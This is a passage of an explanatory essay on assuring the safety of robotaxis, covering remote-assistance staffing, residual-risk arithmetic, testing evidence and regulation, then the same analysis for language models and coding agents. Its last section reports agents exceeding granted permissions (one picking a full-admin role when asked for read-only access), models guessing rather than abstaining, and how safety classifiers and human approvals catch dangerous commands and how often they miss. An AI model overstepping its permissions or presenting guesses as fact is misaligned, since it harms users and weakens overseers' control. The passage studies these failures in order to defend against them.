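The 20 operators keep up as long as each car drives for at least about 39 minutes between requests. Below that, the queue builds quickly. When the interval drops from an hour to six minutes, half of the fleet is standing still after about five minutes, so a manager who waits for complaints from the street will act too late.

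Stationary cars can also slow the operators' work. If blocked streets make each request take two minutes instead of one, only 60 cars keep moving and each stop lasts 74 minutes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected something similar in San Francisco. Poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car separately.

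Staffing plans usually rest on the assumption that cars run into trouble at different times. With 800 cars that run into trouble independently, the load is steady enough to predict, and a few spare operators can cover the busy minutes. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects all the cars in an area at once, and the average from ordinary days is then almost useless for estimating how many operators are needed. Backup channels have the same weakness when a single cause disables both the main channel and the backup.

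To keep up with one request every six minutes, the hypothetical company would need at least 114 operators, nearly six times as many as it has. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If nine out of ten confirmations are unnecessary, removing them brings the interval between requests back to an hour, and the original 20 operators are enough.

Waymo now marks regions that have a blackout, which gives its cars more context so that they send fewer requests about dead traffic lights. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Marking blackouts carries a risk, because a car that no longer asks for confirmation will proceed in cases where an assistant would have stopped it. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that the cars handle dead lights well, but the company has not published how often assistants answered no.

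### Rules for remote staff

California began revising its rules for driverless cars in 2024, and the new version took effect in stages from April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area electronically, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the California State Assembly paper notes that each report must state whether several cars of the same make were stuck at the same time, which would reveal a shared cause that might be missed in separate reports.

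A state law signed in September 2026 goes further, though it applies only from July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If the whole fleet fails, it must immediately tell the local authorities where its cars are, and send technicians to any it cannot recover remotely. Communications capacity alone would not have helped the invented company, which had too few operators.

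An earlier draft of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ignored how often cars need help. The queue example partly supports the objection. The ratio would give the company 267 operators, of whom about 13 would be busy on an ordinary day, but a rule based on ordinary request rates would leave the company unprepared for a power cut. A better requirement would specify an emergency, such as the loss of all traffic lights in a third of the city, and limit how long cars may stand in traffic while it lasts. Outsiders can't yet calculate whether Waymo could meet such a limit. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars, SFCTA reports.

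### What the person has to be told

A driver who takes over needs to know how much time is left, what the problem is and what the car will do in the meantime. With only the words "take over", the driver does not know whether to look for roadworks ahead or expect weak brakes. De Campos and colleagues' prototype Volvo gave some of this information in advance. Its display counted down the time until the automation would no longer be fit to drive, and strips of light on the dashboard and steering wheel showed the current mode and the remaining time. This let the driver finish a message before having to take over. A countdown is possible when the car can predict the handover, as with a roundabout on the map, but not when a failure is unexpected.

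A remote assistant starts with even less, having not been in the car. To answer a question about a dark junction, the assistant needs live images from every side, the car's list of detected objects, and the action it proposes. By comparing the list with the images, the assistant can notice a cyclist the car has missed. The screen should also show how long the car has been waiting and whether it is blocking anyone, so that a car in front of an ambulance is dealt with first. If 50 other cars nearby have sent the same question, a supervisor should see that too and answer it once for the whole area.

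Another risk of confirmation requests is that a human assistant with a long queue may begin to approve them without looking when nearly every answer is yes. The requests then delay the car without adding safety. Companies could test for this by occasionally inserting recorded scenes in which the right answer is no.

### When nobody answers

A car that asks its driver to take over and gets no response must eventually stop by itself. Remote assistance needs an equivalent rule. In San Francisco, some cars stayed where they were while waiting for advice, which affected the traffic behind them in the same way as a breakdown. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit. A system that waits for help by pausing in a live lane, in a way no human driver would, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4.

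A time limit on each request would help. A car could send its request before it reaches the junction, while it still has room to pull over. If no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds, the car could leave the traffic lane or turn into a street where it needs no advice. The fallback must not require remote help, because the same power cut may have brought down the mobile network. Smith also raises the possibility that the assistant answers but the car rejects every suggestion as unsafe. A technician then has to come, and the car should send for one without waiting for a third or fourth rejection.

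The company also needs a fleet-wide limit. When requests exceed what its operators can handle, it should stop accepting new trips and send cars to parking places while most can still move. Waymo tried something like this in the floods of 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

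## Judging whether the whole system is safe enough

An assessor, who may work for an approval authority or sit on the manufacturer's safety board, has to accept or refuse a complete vehicle. Good separate results for the monitor, the fallback and the handover are not enough, because an excellent handover is useless if the monitor never triggers it. The assessor has to combine the figures into one estimate of the remaining risk and check how much evidence supports each figure.

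### Adding up the remaining risk

A hazardous exit is an event in which the car leaves its competence in a way that could injure someone. The rate of dangerous events per hour, D, is then

D = λ × [m + (1 − m) × h] + F × r

- λ is the number of hazardous exits per hour.
- m is the share of those exits that the monitor misses.
- h is the share of detected exits in which the handover fails, because neither a person nor the car's own fallback makes the situation safe in time.
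- F is the number of false alarms per hour.
- r is the probability that a needless fallback is itself dangerous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has one hazardous exit per 1,000 hours, its monitor misses 10% of them, and 5% of handovers fail. In 10,000 hours, the car has ten exits. The monitor misses one, and 5% of the handovers for the other nine fail, which adds 0.45. The total is 1.45 dangerous events, before counting false alarms. As with a backup channel, even perfect handovers would not remove the missed exits, so at least one dangerous event per 10,000 hours would remain.

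Now suppose the monitor also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and one needless fallback in 1,000 is dangerous:

| Dangerous events per 10,000 hours | Missed exits | Failed handovers | Needless fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.55 |
| Handovers never fail | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Monitor misses 5%, same false alarms | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
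| Monitor misses 5%, ten times the false alarms | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Half as many hazardous exits | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

A stricter threshold that halves the misses but multiplies the false alarms by ten makes this car more dangerous. Halving the number of exits helps most, and the manufacturer can do that by improving the model or by keeping the car out of conditions it handles badly.

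The missed share has to reflect how often exits occur in each condition. If a monitor misses 2% of exits in clear weather and 18% in fog, a test with equal numbers of clear-weather and fog exits gives 10%. If nine in ten exits in operation happen in fog, the true share is 16.4%, and the total without false alarms rises from 1.45 to about 2.06.

A dangerous event does not always end in a crash, so to compare the car with human drivers, the assessor also needs the share of these events that injure someone and the injury rate of human drivers on the same roads.

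### How much driving the evidence takes

Suppose the manufacturer claims that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazardous exits. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of catching n independent exits in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The manufacturer therefore needs about 300 exits without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. At one exit per 1,000 hours, that takes about 300,000 hours of driving.

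| Claimed limit on missed exits | Exits needed with no miss | Exits needed with one miss | Hours of driving with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 3 million |

One car driving day and night would need 34 years to reach 300,000 hours, while 100 cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days. The test is also hard to pass. A monitor that misses only 0.5% of exits, half the claimed limit, has about a 22% chance of detecting all 299.

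The calculation assumes that engineers can find the exits the monitor missed. If they identify exits only by the monitor's alarms, they will always measure a missed share of zero. They need another method, such as having people review a random sample of recordings or using software to check afterwards for pedestrians the car detected too late. The exits must also be independent, so if fifty cars fail in the same fog bank on the same morning, engineers should count them as closer to one exit than to fifty.

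Software updates make the problem worse. Retraining a model in a regulated safety system creates a new version that must be validated and assessed again, according to a paper on AI for the UN's vehicle regulators, as summarised by the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that updates its network every three months would need about 330 cars, each driving ten hours a day, to collect 300 exits per version. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new network, but the network may fail in situations the recordings do not contain.

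### Simulation, fault injection and staged tests

Engineers can cause exits deliberately instead of waiting for them. In fault injection, they create a failure, for instance by disconnecting a radar or delaying its messages, and check whether the monitor reacts and the fallback works. This can produce hundreds of exits in a few days. In simulation, they can vary traffic and weather without risk to anyone, but the network may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. Staged tests on a track use real sensors and brakes but allow far fewer repetitions.

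Each method gives good evidence about some terms of the formula. Fault injection, for example, can show that the car detects a dead radar and stops safely. But none of the methods measures how often exits occur in traffic, because engineers decide how often to cause them during testing.

Simulators are also worst at covering unknown situations. In their paper on perceptual uncertainty, Czarnecki and Salay describe "unknown unknowns" as relevant situations that nobody can construct from current knowledge. A simulator is built from what its programmers knew about, so testers cannot use it to produce these situations deliberately. Czarnecki and Salay conclude that finding them takes extensive validation testing and field data.

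Field data can help estimate how often future exits will have causes not yet recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's, is based on the number of causes that have occurred exactly once. Suppose engineers sort 300 recorded exits by cause and find 24 causes with a single exit each. The estimate is that 24/300, or 8%, of future exits will have a cause not yet on the list. If the monitor misses half of those, it misses 4% of all exits, which contradicts the 1% claim even if the monitor catches every exit with a known cause. The result depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes, so the assessor should ask to see the list.

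### What the standards ask for

Inspecting the software does not replace this evidence. Conventional certification examines every path the program can take, often with mathematical proofs of correctness. Valentin (2022) explains in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* why this rarely works for deep networks. A network often has millions of intermediate values with no individual meaning, so an inspector can't check whether the network has captured a known rule. The values also have too many combinations to enumerate.

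The industry's standards therefore require developers to follow a process and argue that the system is safe enough. ISO 21448 (2022), which covers performance limitations rather than faults, sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no universal figure for that risk, so developers must define and justify their own criterion. Its requirements continue after the sale because field data may reveal new hazards.

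ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to learned components. It covers safety requirements for the model, selecting and checking training data, and monitoring in operation. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects evidence about the model to the vehicle's safety. Assessors can use it to structure their questions about a perception network, but it does not specify an error rate above which they should reject the network.

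UL 4600 (2020), which Koopman helped write, is an American standard for autonomous products. It is built around the safety case and lists topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of technology and tests to the developer. It also requires independent assessment and feedback from operation.

### Safety cases and their indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. Its main claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in one city during the day. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, support the main one, for example that the monitor catches 99% of hazardous exits.

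The operational design domain (ODD) limits what the safety case has to cover. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that this works only if the vehicle has strategies for staying inside its ODD. The paper treats the minimal risk condition as one of these strategies and calls for a hierarchy of such conditions to suit different kinds of degradation.

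Some of the assumptions will turn out to be wrong. A safety performance indicator, as Schubert and colleagues use the term, is a measurement attached to a claim, which tests during operation whether the assumptions behind it still hold. A runtime monitor judges one output in a fraction of a second, whereas an indicator may take weeks of fleet data to show that the argument for the whole car has failed. The formula suggests a basic set:

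| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| At most one hazardous exit per 1,000 hours | Exits per 1,000 hours, from alarms and from reviewed recordings |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of exits | Share of exits in randomly chosen recordings that had no alarm |
| At most 5% of handovers fail | Share of handovers that end late, in a near miss or with no response |
| Needless fallbacks are rarely dangerous | Near misses shortly after false alarms |

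Each indicator needs a limit and an agreed response. Suppose a fleet drives 20,000 hours in its first month. The first assumption allows 20 exits, but the company finds 35. If the assumption were true, a count that high would occur less than once in 500 months. The company should restrict or withdraw the cars, because every later step of the argument uses the assumed exit rate.

Crashes are a lagging indicator, since they record harm already done. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested leading indicators, which measure danger before harm occurs, on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. Near-crashes are more numerous than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. But if a car calculates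 such distances from its own perception, it will leave out any pedestrians it fails to detect.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN adopted new global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules have two parts. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these were likely to include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into national law.

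Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The regulators planned to adopt the accompanying guidance in March 2027.

The rules cover Level 3 and above, so they include both driverless taxis and motorway systems that hand over to a driver. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, submit a safety case, monitor its cars in service and report serious events. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This approach suits learned models, which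 can pass any fixed set of tests and still fail in situations the tests don't cover, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement.

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain how they apply this standard and treats no single approach as better. In comments on possible rules for the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a documentation exercise. It asked for crash reports to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether a system had failed, and whether the car had requested a takeover or begun a fallback,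 along with the miles driven. An assessor needs much the same data for the residual-risk formula.

The UN rules are also open-ended about the fallback. According to another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a car must reach what they call a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, so it could stop in its lane or drive to the nearest parking spot. China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026 and applying to new vehicle types from July 2027, is stricter. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside if the driver does not take over, and that after a severe failure it must at least stop in its own lane.

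*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission amended in March 2026, requires a driverless vehicle's system to recognise the boundaries of its ODD, diagnose its own faults and evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task. Engineers can name and measure all the listed ODD conditions, such as rain, fog and light. The regulation treats missed detections that occur without a fault as a matter of operational safety, and the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The performance requirements do not specify what share of missed detections the car itself must notice.

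A car can also follow a rule and still do harm. The 2022 regulation requires the system to aim to stop after an accident and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise taxi did both in that order, and dragged the pedestrian during the manoeuvre. The regulation also gives the highest priority to protecting human life, so an assessor would have grounds to refuse that design, but only if they asked what the car does when someone may be underneath it.

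Regulators are still considering several gaps in the UN rules. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that lack specific assessment provisions. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end models because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. GlobalAutoRegs summarises these papers. The group that will consider amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

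### When to refuse

An assessor can also approve less than the manufacturer asked for. Evidence from 29 exits without a miss can't support a 1% claim, but it might support a small fleet at low speed, on condition that the company collects the rest. Some answers should lead to refusal even then:

| Question | Answer that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|
| How did you find the exits that the monitor missed? | "We counted its alarms." |
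| Where do your exit rate and missed share come from? | Only from simulations and staged tests, with no data from the planned area |
| What could disable the model, the monitor and the fallback together? | "Nothing", or no analysis of shared sensors, power and training data |
| Where will the car be if nobody responds to its request? | Wherever it happens to be at that moment |
| Can the remote team cope if the whole fleet asks for help at once? | A staffing plan based on average days |
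| Which software version produced this evidence? | An earlier one, with no argument for why the results still apply |
| Which measurement would make you withdraw the cars, and who decides? | No fixed limit, or nobody with the authority to stop the service |

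## Applying the same steps to language models and software agents

The steps that engineers follow for cars also apply to language models that answer questions and to software agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files in a loop until they finish a task. A company that offers a language model to the public has no equivalent of a carmaker's list of the roads and weather a car was designed for, because people ask the same model about tax law, skin rashes and broken code. Some steps, usually including stopping, are easier than in a car.

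### Competence without a written domain

Model scope, the set of inputs on which a model is correct, also applies to text, but a question can have many right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the plausible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors, and counts "I don't know" as valid. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and it is a silent failure if the model presents it as fact.

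Sometimes the prompt and the response together don't show whether the answer is right. In one example, a user asks about phones and the model describes mobile phones, but the user meant landlines.

Kalai and colleagues can predict part of the scope from the training data. Their argument builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which assessors can also use to predict how many of a car's failures will have new causes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But users can't see how often a fact appeared in the training data, so they can't use this method to decide which answers to distrust.

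A company can specify something closer to an operational design domain (ODD) for an agent, though it covers permissions rather than tasks. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier takes into account whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command could discard unsaved work. Such checks can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but they won't find a wrong formula in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

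Unlike a car, an agent can also test its output before anyone relies on it, but engineers still have to define "correct". In SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding agents, a change to a program is correct if it passes the unit tests, which are small automatic checks. The standard in FrontierCode, listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, is whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, so a clumsy repair that passes unit tests could still fail.

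### Signals of a wrong answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The signal that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer's four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the answer's probability is about 0.36.

This number mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model might put nearly all its probability on the right date but divide it among "14 March", "March 14" and "the fourteenth of March", so each version looks doubtful.

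Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, removes the effect of wording. The monitor samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten answers give the same date in different words, the entropy is 0. It is 0.50 if eight give one date and two give another, and 1.61 if they give five dates twice each. A simpler version checks whether two answers agree.

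Both versions miss an error that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It always answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. Even if the answers were split evenly between 2 and 3, 44% of the possible pairs matched, and any other split would give more matches. They also asked three times for Kalai's birthday, telling the model to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. A monitor that looks for disagreement would have rejected those.

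The model had trouble counting letters because it reads text as tokens. A related model counted them reliably by spelling the word out first, which removed an error that repeated sampling could have missed.

Another signal is the model's stated confidence. The user can ask the model how sure it is, or tell it to answer only when its confidence is above a certain level. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. It adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones, which rewards models for sounding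 sure.

A probe reads the model's internal activations instead. Engineers train it on outputs they have labelled right or wrong, much like the monitors trained on an object detector's mistakes. If all the labels come from trivia questions, engineers have no good reason to trust the probe's scores on contracts or database commands until they have tested it on those tasks.

Unfamiliar tasks are a problem for the other signals too. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data among the causes of errors. On such prompts, a model's probabilities may stay concentrated and its samples may still agree. Engineers can use conformal prediction to set a threshold for any of these signals, but its guarantee no longer holds when users start asking different kinds of questions.

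### How much an agreement check helps

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the effect of checking two answers against each other. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice, then read both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the user received the first answer, and otherwise the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

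| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safety gain is 0.30, the residual hazard 0.14 and the availability cost 0.07. The check removed about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, a much better trade-off than the three runway monitors achieved together. Even so, a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

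The check caught only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. The model already declined to answer about a third of the questions without any check, so perhaps its remaining errors were more often ones it repeated.

The researchers also tried telling the models the scoring rule. When each wrong answer lost one point, including this rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. The agreement check alone raised it to 0.28, and using both raised it to 0.30. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, including the rule helped about as much as the check.

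The instruction was not enough when a wrong answer lost three points. At that penalty, a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, and they would have done better by refusing every question. A company therefore couldn't rely on these models to judge when to answer if mistakes had serious consequences.

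### Guessing and abstaining

Newer models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A revised version in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

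The rate therefore covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of these at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

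A high rate doesn't mean that a model knows little. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. The published scores also allow an approximate breakdown for three of the others:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

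Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in 25 for Argon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

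Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But on the revised questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on the way developers score their models. Ordinary scoring counts only right answers, so on 100 questions where a model has a 20% chance of being right on each, it would average 20 points by guessing and get none by abstaining. Developers who train or select models for a high score will therefore favour the ones that guess. In an example from their 2026 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

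"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, an agent that reports that it can't repair a program gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair, so the benchmark gives developers no reason to train agents to hand a task back.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering then earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

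Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not inevitable because a model can abstain. The positions are compatible if the proof counts a refusal as a failure to match the right answer. Refusing every question would prevent false statements but make the model useless.

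### Reduced modes for an agent

A question-answering model has a simple fallback, which is to say that it doesn't know. An agent needs more options, because its errors can change files, accounts and running services:

| Mode | What the agent can still do | When it does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Examine files and logs and report what it finds | A person acts on a wrong diagnosis |
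| Fewer tools | Edit code, for example, but not use the network | A permitted tool can cause the damage |
| Drafts for approval | Prepare a change for a person to apply | The person approves without reading |
| Rollback | Make changes, with a saved copy of the earlier state | The action has effects outside the copy, such as a sent email |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one restricted mode, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools. The sandbox is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A company that finds this tedious may be tempted to switch off all restrictions.

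When auto mode's classifier blocks a single action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. The agent's commands may have been valid, in which case a monitor that looked only for broken code would have accepted them.

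How cautious an agent should be depends on whether someone can undo its action. Anthropic graded harm in recorded sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A company could use such a scale to choose the agent's mode in advance. If a wrong action would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The ratio may be in the thousands when a wrong action would destroy irreplaceable data, and no current confidence signal is accurate enough to justify acting alone in that case.

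### A half-finished database migration

Unlike a moving car, software can often stop immediately and safely. For example, an agent editing a copy of a program can stop in the middle of a line without harming anyone, because the users still have the old version.

A database migration, which changes how a live system stores its data, can be an exception. Suppose an online shop stores 600,000 prices in pounds and wants to store them in pence. An agent multiplies each price by 100 and overwrites the old value, at 5,000 prices a minute. After 48 minutes it reaches prices in an unexpected currency, its uncertainty rises, and it stops.

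The database now contains 240,000 prices in pence and 360,000 in pounds. If the shop's software still treats prices as pounds, it charges £500 for a £5 book whose price the agent converted. If it treats them as pence, it charges 5p for a £5 book the agent hadn't reached. Nobody can tell from the number 300 whether an item costs £3 or £300. Running the conversion again from the start would multiply the first 240,000 prices by 100 a second time.

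Restoring the whole database from a backup would repair the prices, but it would also delete the 960 orders customers had placed, at 20 a minute, since the migration began. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the stopped agent is fail-safe as a component, while the shop is fail-unsafe.

For a small table, the agent could put all the changes in one transaction, which the database either completes as a whole or cancels. A transaction lasting two hours could block other work on the prices, though, and it can't recall emails or payments. A migration of this size needs a sequence with safe stopping places:

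1. Add an empty column for prices in pence, and leave the pounds column alone.
2. Change the shop's software so that it writes every new or altered price to both columns.
3. Fill in the remaining pence values in batches, recording which rows are finished.
4. Check that every pence value is 100 times the value in pounds.
5. Switch the shop to reading pence, while it continues to write both columns.
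6. Delete the pounds column after several weeks without problems.

If the agent stops during the first four steps, the shop keeps using the complete pounds column. After the fifth step, a person can switch the shop back. Only the last step destroys information, and it can wait until someone has time to review it.

The monitor must account for the same sequence. If a classifier blocked the agent's command halfway through the original migration, which overwrites prices, it would create the dangerous mixture of prices. An approval request at that point would leave the shop in this state until somebody replied. Before the first command runs, the company should therefore require a plan with safe stopping places.

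### Requests for help and approval

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accepted 97% of requests to run a command or make a change. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

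Adding the human testers as a second channel would have helped very little, because they mostly blocked commands that the classifier also caught. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers blocked six, about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

These figures have limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The experiment doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were justified. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant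 requests for approval, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm (level 7 or higher on its scale) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

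Users pay more attention to plans than to requests for single permissions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are evidently reading it. A company with one careful reviewer should have that person review the migration plan rather than 120 separate requests to convert 5,000 prices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

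Agents also ask for help without being blocked. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. They seem to have moved from checking every step to supervising the agent and watching for anything unusual. This kind of supervision fails when the agent's mistake looks ordinary.

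The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments. It may ask which colour a button should be and then delete the wrong table without asking. To measure this, a company could give the agent a mix of possible and impossible tasks and count how often it hands back each kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. An agent given an impossible task should not only stay within its permissions but also report that it failed.

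When an agent hands a task back, the person needs to know what it has already changed to decide whether to continue or reverse the work. Instead of reporting only "The migration failed", the agent should state which of the six steps it completed, which column the shop is reading and how to switch back. It should take these facts from the database, because its own summary may contain the error that made it stop.
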